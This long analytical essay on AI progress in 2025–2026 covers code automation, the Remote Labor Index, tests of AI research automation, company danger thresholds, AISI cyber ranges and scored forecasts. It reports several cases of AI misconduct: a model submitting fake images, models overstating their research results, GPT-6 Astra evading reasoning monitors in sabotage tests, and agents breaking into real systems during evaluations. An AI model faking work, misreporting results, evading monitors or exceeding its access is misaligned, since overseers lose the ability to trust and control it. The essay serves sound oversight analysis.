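In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The six-month deadline fell in September 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites an October 2026 securities filing as saying that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions that September.

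Amodei did not say whose code he meant. For Anthropic's own code, the forecast had come true within a year of the deadline, and possibly much sooner. Elsewhere it took longer or has not happened. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that gave its developers unlimited AI tools. AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code changes by April 2026, seven months after the deadline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17 percent of changes to the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. That is a minimum, because a programmer can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace.

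The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of labour saved. Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines a month. If AI takes over 9,000 of them, its share is 90 percent and the team saves most of its time. If the team still writes 10,000 lines and AI adds another 90,000, the share is again 90 percent, but the team saves no time, and the extra code may or may not be useful.

Anthropic reports that in the third quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If they had written a tenth of that themselves, they would have been typing over 4.5 times as much as in 2024. That is unlikely, because the company says they increasingly direct and review. Claude's true share is therefore probably well above 90 percent. But product output did not necessarily grow as much as the volume of code, and neither that volume nor Claude's share of it shows who decided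 what to build. Amodei had said in 2025 that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions.

### Where the gain goes

The study by He and colleagues provides better evidence because it followed the same developers before and after they started using AI. In June 2025 their company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within twelve months, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

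The company roughly met the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at the same time, so the method cannot show whether AI caused it. Developers also chose how much to use AI, and some other comparisons give a smaller effect.

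Developers do not seem to have split their changes into smaller ones to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 and the number that added features more than doubled. Developers who adopted AI produced 44 percent more in parts of the codebase begun since 2022, but only 12 percent more in older parts, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

Review then became the bottleneck, because the company's total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and reviewers commented on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. AI reviewed the changes that people did not. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but faults that make code harder to maintain may take years to appear. The company's spending on its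 main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang studied whether more coding with AI leads to more software reaching users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports their finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

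He and colleagues' results suggest that some of the gain was lost because reviewers could not keep up and work on old code was hard to speed up. Deciding what to build and testing it with customers probably account for more of the loss. The missing downloads have a different cause, which is that people don't get more time to try new software when programmers write it faster. As in radiology, speeding up one part of a job helps less than the speedup alone would suggest.

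### The Remote Labor Index

A test can avoid some of these problems by using whole jobs that somebody paid for. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit developed with Scale AI. An agent receives a client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished work. Human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well as the professional.

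The index has 240 projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours. The projects were worth about $144,000 in total, an average of about $600 each.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 percent for the model of that name, released in November, compared with 17.9 percent for its immediate predecessor and 21.3 percent for the next best model in the comparison.

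Part of the improvement by July came from how the Center for AI Safety ran the agents. A second agent played a demanding client, opened the files, and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other models $50, so the models were not compared on quite equal terms. Even $150 is a quarter of the average project's price.

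Human judges make the index expensive, but replacing them with AI did not work. AI judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

The index is a better guide than an exam to whether AI can replace a worker. In October 2025, models already had Olympiad gold medals and scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but they could finish almost none of the jobs in the index. The index also covers work that other tests neglect. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that mathematics and coding receive 39.7 percent of benchmarking effort, although related occupations make up 3.5 percent of American jobs.

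The index leaves out a lot of what freelancers do, such as finding clients and working out what a vague request means. A 41 percent success rate is also hard for a client to use, because someone has to check every project to find out which ones succeeded. Most employees have further duties that depend on knowing their organisation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own workplace, including graphic design and planning research. The best two models averaged 65 percent of the available marks in October. Newer models were given the test later, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

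Access to information is another obstacle. Wan and colleagues used simulated workers to estimate that AI could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47 percent of American occupations. People made little use of Claude for 79 percent of the tasks where the researchers expected such savings. Apart from physical work, the researchers identified privacy rules and companies' closed computer systems as the main obstacles. Agents taking the Remote Labor Index don't face either of these two obstacles, because they start with all the files.

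Freelance markets began to change well before agents could pass this test. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared Upwork freelancers in occupations more and less exposed to generative AI after the release of ChatGPT. Those in the more exposed occupations got about 2 percent fewer contracts and earned about 5 percent less. The index did not exist then, but the models of 2023 would surely have scored close to zero on it, so someone who waited for a high score would have missed this effect. Work probably fell this early because clients could use a chatbot for small writing jobs without an agent that could complete a large project.

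The effect was small, though, and the index may better predict a larger one. In early December 2026, Fable 5.2's score was less than a month old, too recent to have measurably changed freelancers' earnings. If most clients can get acceptable work at a quarter of the price, contracts in the index's fields should fall noticeably during 2027. If contracts don't fall, finding and understanding clients was a larger part of the job than the index assumes.

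### Machines that frame their own problems

Many AI researchers see programming as the step before AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of these, 17 described a path from coding assistants to systems that make discoveries by themselves. One said a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research.

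Etzioni's first canary is a program that formulates its own learning problems, the part of research that coding does not cover. AI can now help label data and write a loss function when asked, but its ability to choose a good question is harder to test.

Epoch AI tested a related ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI had chosen the problem and the measure of success, so the models failed at an easier task than Etzioni's canary.

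Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their training data already included the human method. Their results have the same weakness as high scores on SWE-bench Verified. A test of invention stops working once the answer enters the models' training data, so testers need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished work to test agents on two research questions. The agents did all the engineering, and the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Two projects is a very small sample, but the outcome is consistent with Epoch AI's. The agents could carry out experiments but had much more trouble producing a result that an expert would accept.

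Anthropic's estimate suggests faster progress. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That is about halfway to the RAND report's trigger of AI automating more than half of AI research. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, and AI judges greatly overrated AI work on the Remote Labor Index. Even if the estimate is accurate, it does not contradict the two failed tests. Most research work consists of building and running experiments, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still be poor at choosing what to investigate.

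On this evidence, AI has not yet met the condition Etzioni called a canary, though it is closer than in 2020, when no program could have attempted any of these tests. The failures also involve models that their makers have since replaced. Outsiders may not know when AI meets the condition, because independent groups can usually test only the models that companies release. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

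## Danger thresholds set by AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI can test their strongest models before releasing them, and both have promised in advance to act on the results. Each sets danger thresholds, which describe a capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and commit the company to stronger safeguards, or to stopping work, if one of its models reaches it. Etzioni's canaries came with no such commitment, so the record of danger thresholds also shows whether companies did what they promised, in addition to whether the warnings were accurate.

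### How the thresholds work

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each pairing a level of capability with the safeguards it would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

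OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. OpenAI used it to rate models from low to critical in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. The rewritten *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must add safeguards before it releases a model rated High or Critical, and also during development if the rating is Critical.

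OpenAI classes a model as High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, according to the wording quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what novices could have managed with tools available in 2021. Without a fixed year, OpenAI would compare each new model with slightly weaker ones already on the market, and no model might ever seem to add much.

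OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. One is being able to produce, without human help, working "zero-day exploits" of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The other is being able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

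These conditions are more precise than Etzioni's, but "meaningful", "many" and "hardened" are still open to dispute. The company that wrote them also runs the tests, judges the results and loses sales if it waits. According to the LessWrong post from 2025, the framework "isn't much of a commitment", and OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do about a Critical model. OpenAI had about sixteen months to work this out.

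### The thresholds crossed so far

| Date | Threshold | Company's finding | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's third safety level, for help with weapons | Could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4 | Released the model with stronger security and safeguards against misuse |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's High level in biology | Treated ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution | Released it with added safeguards |
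| February 2026 | OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity | Treated a model as High for the first time | Strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out for GPT-6 Astra | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | Concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached it | Released the model two days later, with limits on advanced cyber work |
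| November 2026 | OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | Gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating | Released the model |

None of these crossings stopped a release. So far, a danger threshold has worked as a list of things to do before launch.

The two biological entries are also weaker claims than they sound. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help someone make a weapon, as it had done for earlier models, but it had not established that the model could. OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about ChatGPT agent. A company's tests can fail to rule out a danger because the model is dangerous or because the tests are too easy. Acting on doubt seems right when missing a real danger could mean an epidemic, but it makes the date of the crossing a poor estimate of when models gained the capability.

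OpenAI had firmer grounds for rating GPT-6 Astra Critical. On August 7, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that level. In later tests, Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by security experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

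That published evidence covers rather few kinds of system, although the threshold requires "many". OpenAI still gave the model the stricter rating, even though a High rating would have been less burdensome for the company. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test by the security company Irregular, reports that the success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, to 39 percent with Astra, but that neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

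### Did OpenAI do what it had promised?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. In those weeks it isolated its testing environments, extended automatic monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and decided to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. It also held back some large training runs until August 28.

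The threshold may not have caused the pause in training. OpenAI links the pause to a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks and held back the larger runs for longer. Astra was not involved. The break-in, by models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, seems to have slowed training more than the rating did.

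Outsiders can check that a company has added safeguards much more easily than whether they work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and an attacker can try again, though OpenAI has further filters that may catch the attempt. For Astra, its first Critical model, OpenAI also extended its use of programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but this monitoring was becoming less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

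Independent checks have been incomplete. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, took six hours to find a universal method for getting round the safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version before release.

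### The UK institute's network tests

AISI also tests what models can do with their safeguards switched off. It builds imitation company networks, gives a model a starting point and a goal, and leaves it to attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of the attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model averaged 16.

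AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and nobody deliberately left a way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the results that AISI published on December 1.

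| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in one generation, so anyone who watched only for a complete takeover had no warning. The step counts on The Last Ones gave more warning. AISI also estimates the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model can finish 80 percent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and three months later that it was doubling every 4.7 months.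 The first rate means nearly threefold growth in a year, and the second nearly sixfold. Newer models then exceeded even the faster trend.

Zero Energy resembles the second of OpenAI's two Critical conditions, because the models received only a goal and had to plan their own attack on a protected network. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating, which the company had announced three months earlier. In this case, the public got an earlier warning from the company's threshold than from the government's test.

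The test was easier than a real attack would be. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that no person or AI was on duty to respond to the intrusion, one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services on which most organisations now depend. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first taking over the machines that should have blocked access. On the other hand, $168 is very little to spend on breaking into a company, and AISI thinks that a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

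### From thresholds to real attacks

If the cyber thresholds predicted harm well, harmful attacks should have increased some time after a model crossed one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending themselves, has published some evidence on this. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on September 22 that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By November 3 the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the core of its operating system in one month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, warned that day of an unprecedented rise in incidents, though experts had still not seen attackers exploiting flaws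 at a matching rate.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because criminals can use AI in more of their attacks without exploiting many more of the newly discovered flaws.

The details of the attacks do not suggest that the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 caused the rise, although the timing fits closely. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers mostly combined existing software, originally meant for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous. None of that requires a model that can defeat a hardened system, so the Critical rating was too high a threshold for predicting when AI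 would start to increase cybercrime. The High level, which covers models that make attacks easier to carry out at scale, was a better match. OpenAI first applied it about seven months before the rise began.

Accidents during testing also suggest that a model can cause trouble without exceptional skill. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

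Probably too little time has passed since Astra crossed the Critical threshold for the predicted effects to appear. OpenAI controls who can use Astra's most advanced abilities, but nobody can control an open model once people have downloaded it. In 2025 AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and it later found a narrower gap. If the older figures applied to Astra, an open model with similar abilities would appear between about March and July 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements do not show whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, the warning will have helped defenders who used the time to repair their systems. Some seem to be doing so, given the record number of fixes.

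The biological thresholds are harder to score. Attacks with biological weapons are very rare, so even several years without one would reveal little about whether Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent could have helped with one. If a safeguard did prevent an attack, there would also be no attack to show that the company had needed it. Researchers can't ethically run a full experiment to learn whether an unprotected model would have helped a novice make a weapon, so they have to rely on partial tests.

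### When companies change the thresholds

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in the April 2025 revision, explaining that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion did not. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed to OpenAI's 2023 definition, under which a model at the Critical level would have persuasive power "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. He accepted that society would have to deal with much of the problem, but thought OpenAI should still measure it.

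Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, at least about the top level. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could surely cause severe harm. OpenAI may be right that the lower levels belonged elsewhere in its safety work, but it removed the whole scale and has had no persuasion threshold since.

The same revision removed the Low and Medium levels in every area. Mowshowitz regretted this because those levels had let outsiders see how close each model was to danger. He also worried that OpenAI had set the High cyber level too high and that models might move quickly from there to Critical. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in seven months.

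On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped the commitment to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It argued in its announcement that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes this passage and adds that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

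Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

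Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious. If several companies are close together and one pauses, it delays the technology only a little and may hand the lead to a company that cares less. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. A board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him there because he knew he would want to change course once he heard the Sirens.

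Six months later, OpenAI held back training for some weeks while its rivals carried on, which partly undercuts the claim that a company cannot slow down alone. But a few weeks' delay is much easier to bear than the open-ended pause Anthropic had promised, which no company has yet gone through. Since February 2026, outsiders who learn that Anthropic's models have become too capable for its safeguards can no longer expect the company to stop, only that it will have to decide what to do.

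## Lists of forecasts that have been scored

Famous forecasts, such as Simon's about chess and Hinton's about radiologists, are a biased sample. A list of questions written in advance is a fairer test, because the dull questions count as much as the dramatic ones.

Graders usually give such lists a Brier score. For one question, this is the squared difference between the probability p that the forecaster gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

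Brier score = (p − o)²

The score for a list is the average of its question scores, and lower is better. In 2022 a group of skilled forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal, which it won in 2025. Their score on that question was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955, close to the worst possible score of 1. If AI had failed, they would have scored 0.0005. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

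A reasonable forecast can still get a very bad score, because events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 times. With a long list of forecasts, a grader can check whether such events happen more often than that.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who responded were 21 percent of those contacted. Together they estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and winning the World Series of Poker. Each researcher considered only four tasks, so between 24 and 52 people answered each question.

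AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Half the researchers estimated the years by which each task would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

Levermore (2023) scored the first half's answers in February 2023. The median forecasts implied that about nine tasks would be done by then, and Levermore judged that ten had been. The researchers had estimated the overall speed of progress well. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long (about 0.27) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29).

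The researchers were much worse at judging which tasks would come first, though they knew something about the order. A forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks would succeed, and so gave each a 28 percent chance, would have scored 0.22. Levermore also shuffled the dates between tasks and got a score of 0.31, but that single shuffle exaggerates the value of the researchers' ordering, because the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

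Several of the verdicts were also open to dispute. In the forum discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, a reader objected that DeepMind's StarCraft program had beaten 99.8 percent of human players but not the very best. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts doubted that a language model could pass the programming task, because the survey said the system should have only a description of a sorted list and some examples, and the model had trained on large amounts of published code. Levermore replied that the survey restricted what the system could see during the task, not its training data. Levermore revised two verdicts, on StarCraft and on explaining moves in a game, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

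Some readers wanted to count writing a good high-school history essay as achieved. That would have raised the score again, to 0.24, and made the researchers slightly worse than the forecaster with no opinion about the order. The score depends too much on this one milestone to support fine comparisons.

The word "feasible" also makes the forecasts hard to score, because it refers to what laboratories could do, while a grader can see only what they have done. The researchers gave AI a 90 percent chance of beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds within six years. It had not done so by 2023, perhaps because no leading laboratory had seriously tried. Levermore counted only publicly reported successes, but guessed that if laboratories had attempted four of the neglected tasks a year earlier, they would have had a 40 to 50 percent chance of managing two.

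### The same questions six years later

The writer Scott Alexander graded the 2016 list separately in *Through a Glass Darkly* and was at first amazed by its accuracy. By his count, six tasks had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. But AI Impacts had put the same questions to a mostly new group of researchers in the summer of 2022, and their answers were much worse. Their median forecast for winning at poker was 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten champions in 2019. Alexander also counted five tasks that ChatGPT accomplished about three months after the survey closed, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

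Alexander suspects that researchers say a moderately hard task is five to ten years away whenever they are asked. In 2016 that happened to be about right. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, which is half the shift expected if researchers always gave the same number of years. If they had a fixed date in mind, it would not have moved. If he is right, the good score for 2016 owed a lot to the survey's timing.

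*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a larger survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the combined forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, which included the release of ChatGPT, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. The answers still depended heavily on how the question was worded. Researchers who named a year put the event 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

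### Ten years on

Half of the researchers surveyed in 2016 named years, and 28 of their 32 median dates had passed by August 2026. The exceptions were deciphering a newly discovered language (2036), writing a best-selling novel (2046), winning the Putnam mathematics competition (2051) and proving theorems fit for top journals (2066). Adding up the medians implies that this half expected about 18 tasks to be feasible by mid-2026, and the other half about 13. The published paper averaged the two kinds of answer and put 20 of the 32 dates within ten years.

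| Task | Median date | What had happened | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | A program beat champions in 2019 | On time |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not done by 2023 | Late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About the end of 2021 | Not done by 2023 | Late |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | Graders disagreed in 2023; strong evidence by 2025 | At most about two years late |
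| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | Done in 2023, by Alexander's count | On time |
| Write simple Python code from a description and examples | 2026 | Done in 2021, by Alexander's count | Five years early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | Done in 2022, by Alexander's count | Four years early |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions | 2026 | Not done by 2023 | Not early |
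| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | Not done by 2023 | Not early |
| Compose a song that reaches the US Top 40 | 2026 | Not done by 2023 | Not early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | Gold medal in the Olympiad in 2025 | 26 years early, if the Olympiad counts |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, including choosing them | 2066 | Much harder theorems in 2026, but on problems people had posed | 40 years early, if that counts |

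The 2023 gradings show only that the LEGO, race and song tasks were not achieved earlier than forecast. Among the tasks that graders could judge, text and code came earlier than forecast, while some games and the robot laundry were late. The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. The researchers who gave probabilities put the chance of success within ten years at 57.5 percent for assembling LEGO, 55 percent for folding laundry, 30 percent for the race, 27.5 percent for the song and 5 percent for the Putnam. They seem to have ranked the tasks with human difficulty in mind, since a child can build a LEGO set but very few adults can do well in the Putnam.

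### The 2022 tournament

Many machine-learning researchers had probably never thought about these dates before the survey. Practised forecasters might do better, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested some of them. From June to October 2022, 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, forecast the answers to 172 questions about those threats. By mid-2025, 38 of the answers were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

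Four of the results concerned tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
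| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad milestone an 8.6 percent chance, for a Brier score of 0.835, so they were also badly wrong, though less so than the superforecasters. The four misses are not independent evidence, because all four tests depended on how fast language models would improve, and anyone who underestimated that in 2022 was likely to be wrong on every one.

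Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier contest with similar results, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the actual result on MATH was at the very top of the range they had thought possible. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

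The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies. They expected direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, to collect at least 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but it collected 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

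The organisers also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserved more trust. Participants disagreed about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and if the more accurate short-run forecasters had mostly been on one side, that would have been some reason to agree with them. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero, so the tournament does not show that either the worried or the unworried participants were better forecasters. The result is weak evidence about AI risk in particular, because most of the 38 questions were not about AI.

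### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead. The 421 respondents differed greatly from the tournament's superforecasters. Epoch AI reports that most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would end extremely badly.

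| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming tasks | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
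| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the largest miss. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but partly by luck. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and about 10 percent too high among those who answered afterwards, and the two errors happened to offset each other. Also, the starting figure of 24 percent came from OpenAI, while the final result was measured by Epoch AI, whose own tests gave o3 at most 18.7 percent.

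The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions were the reason, but OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark makes it more plausible that they were.

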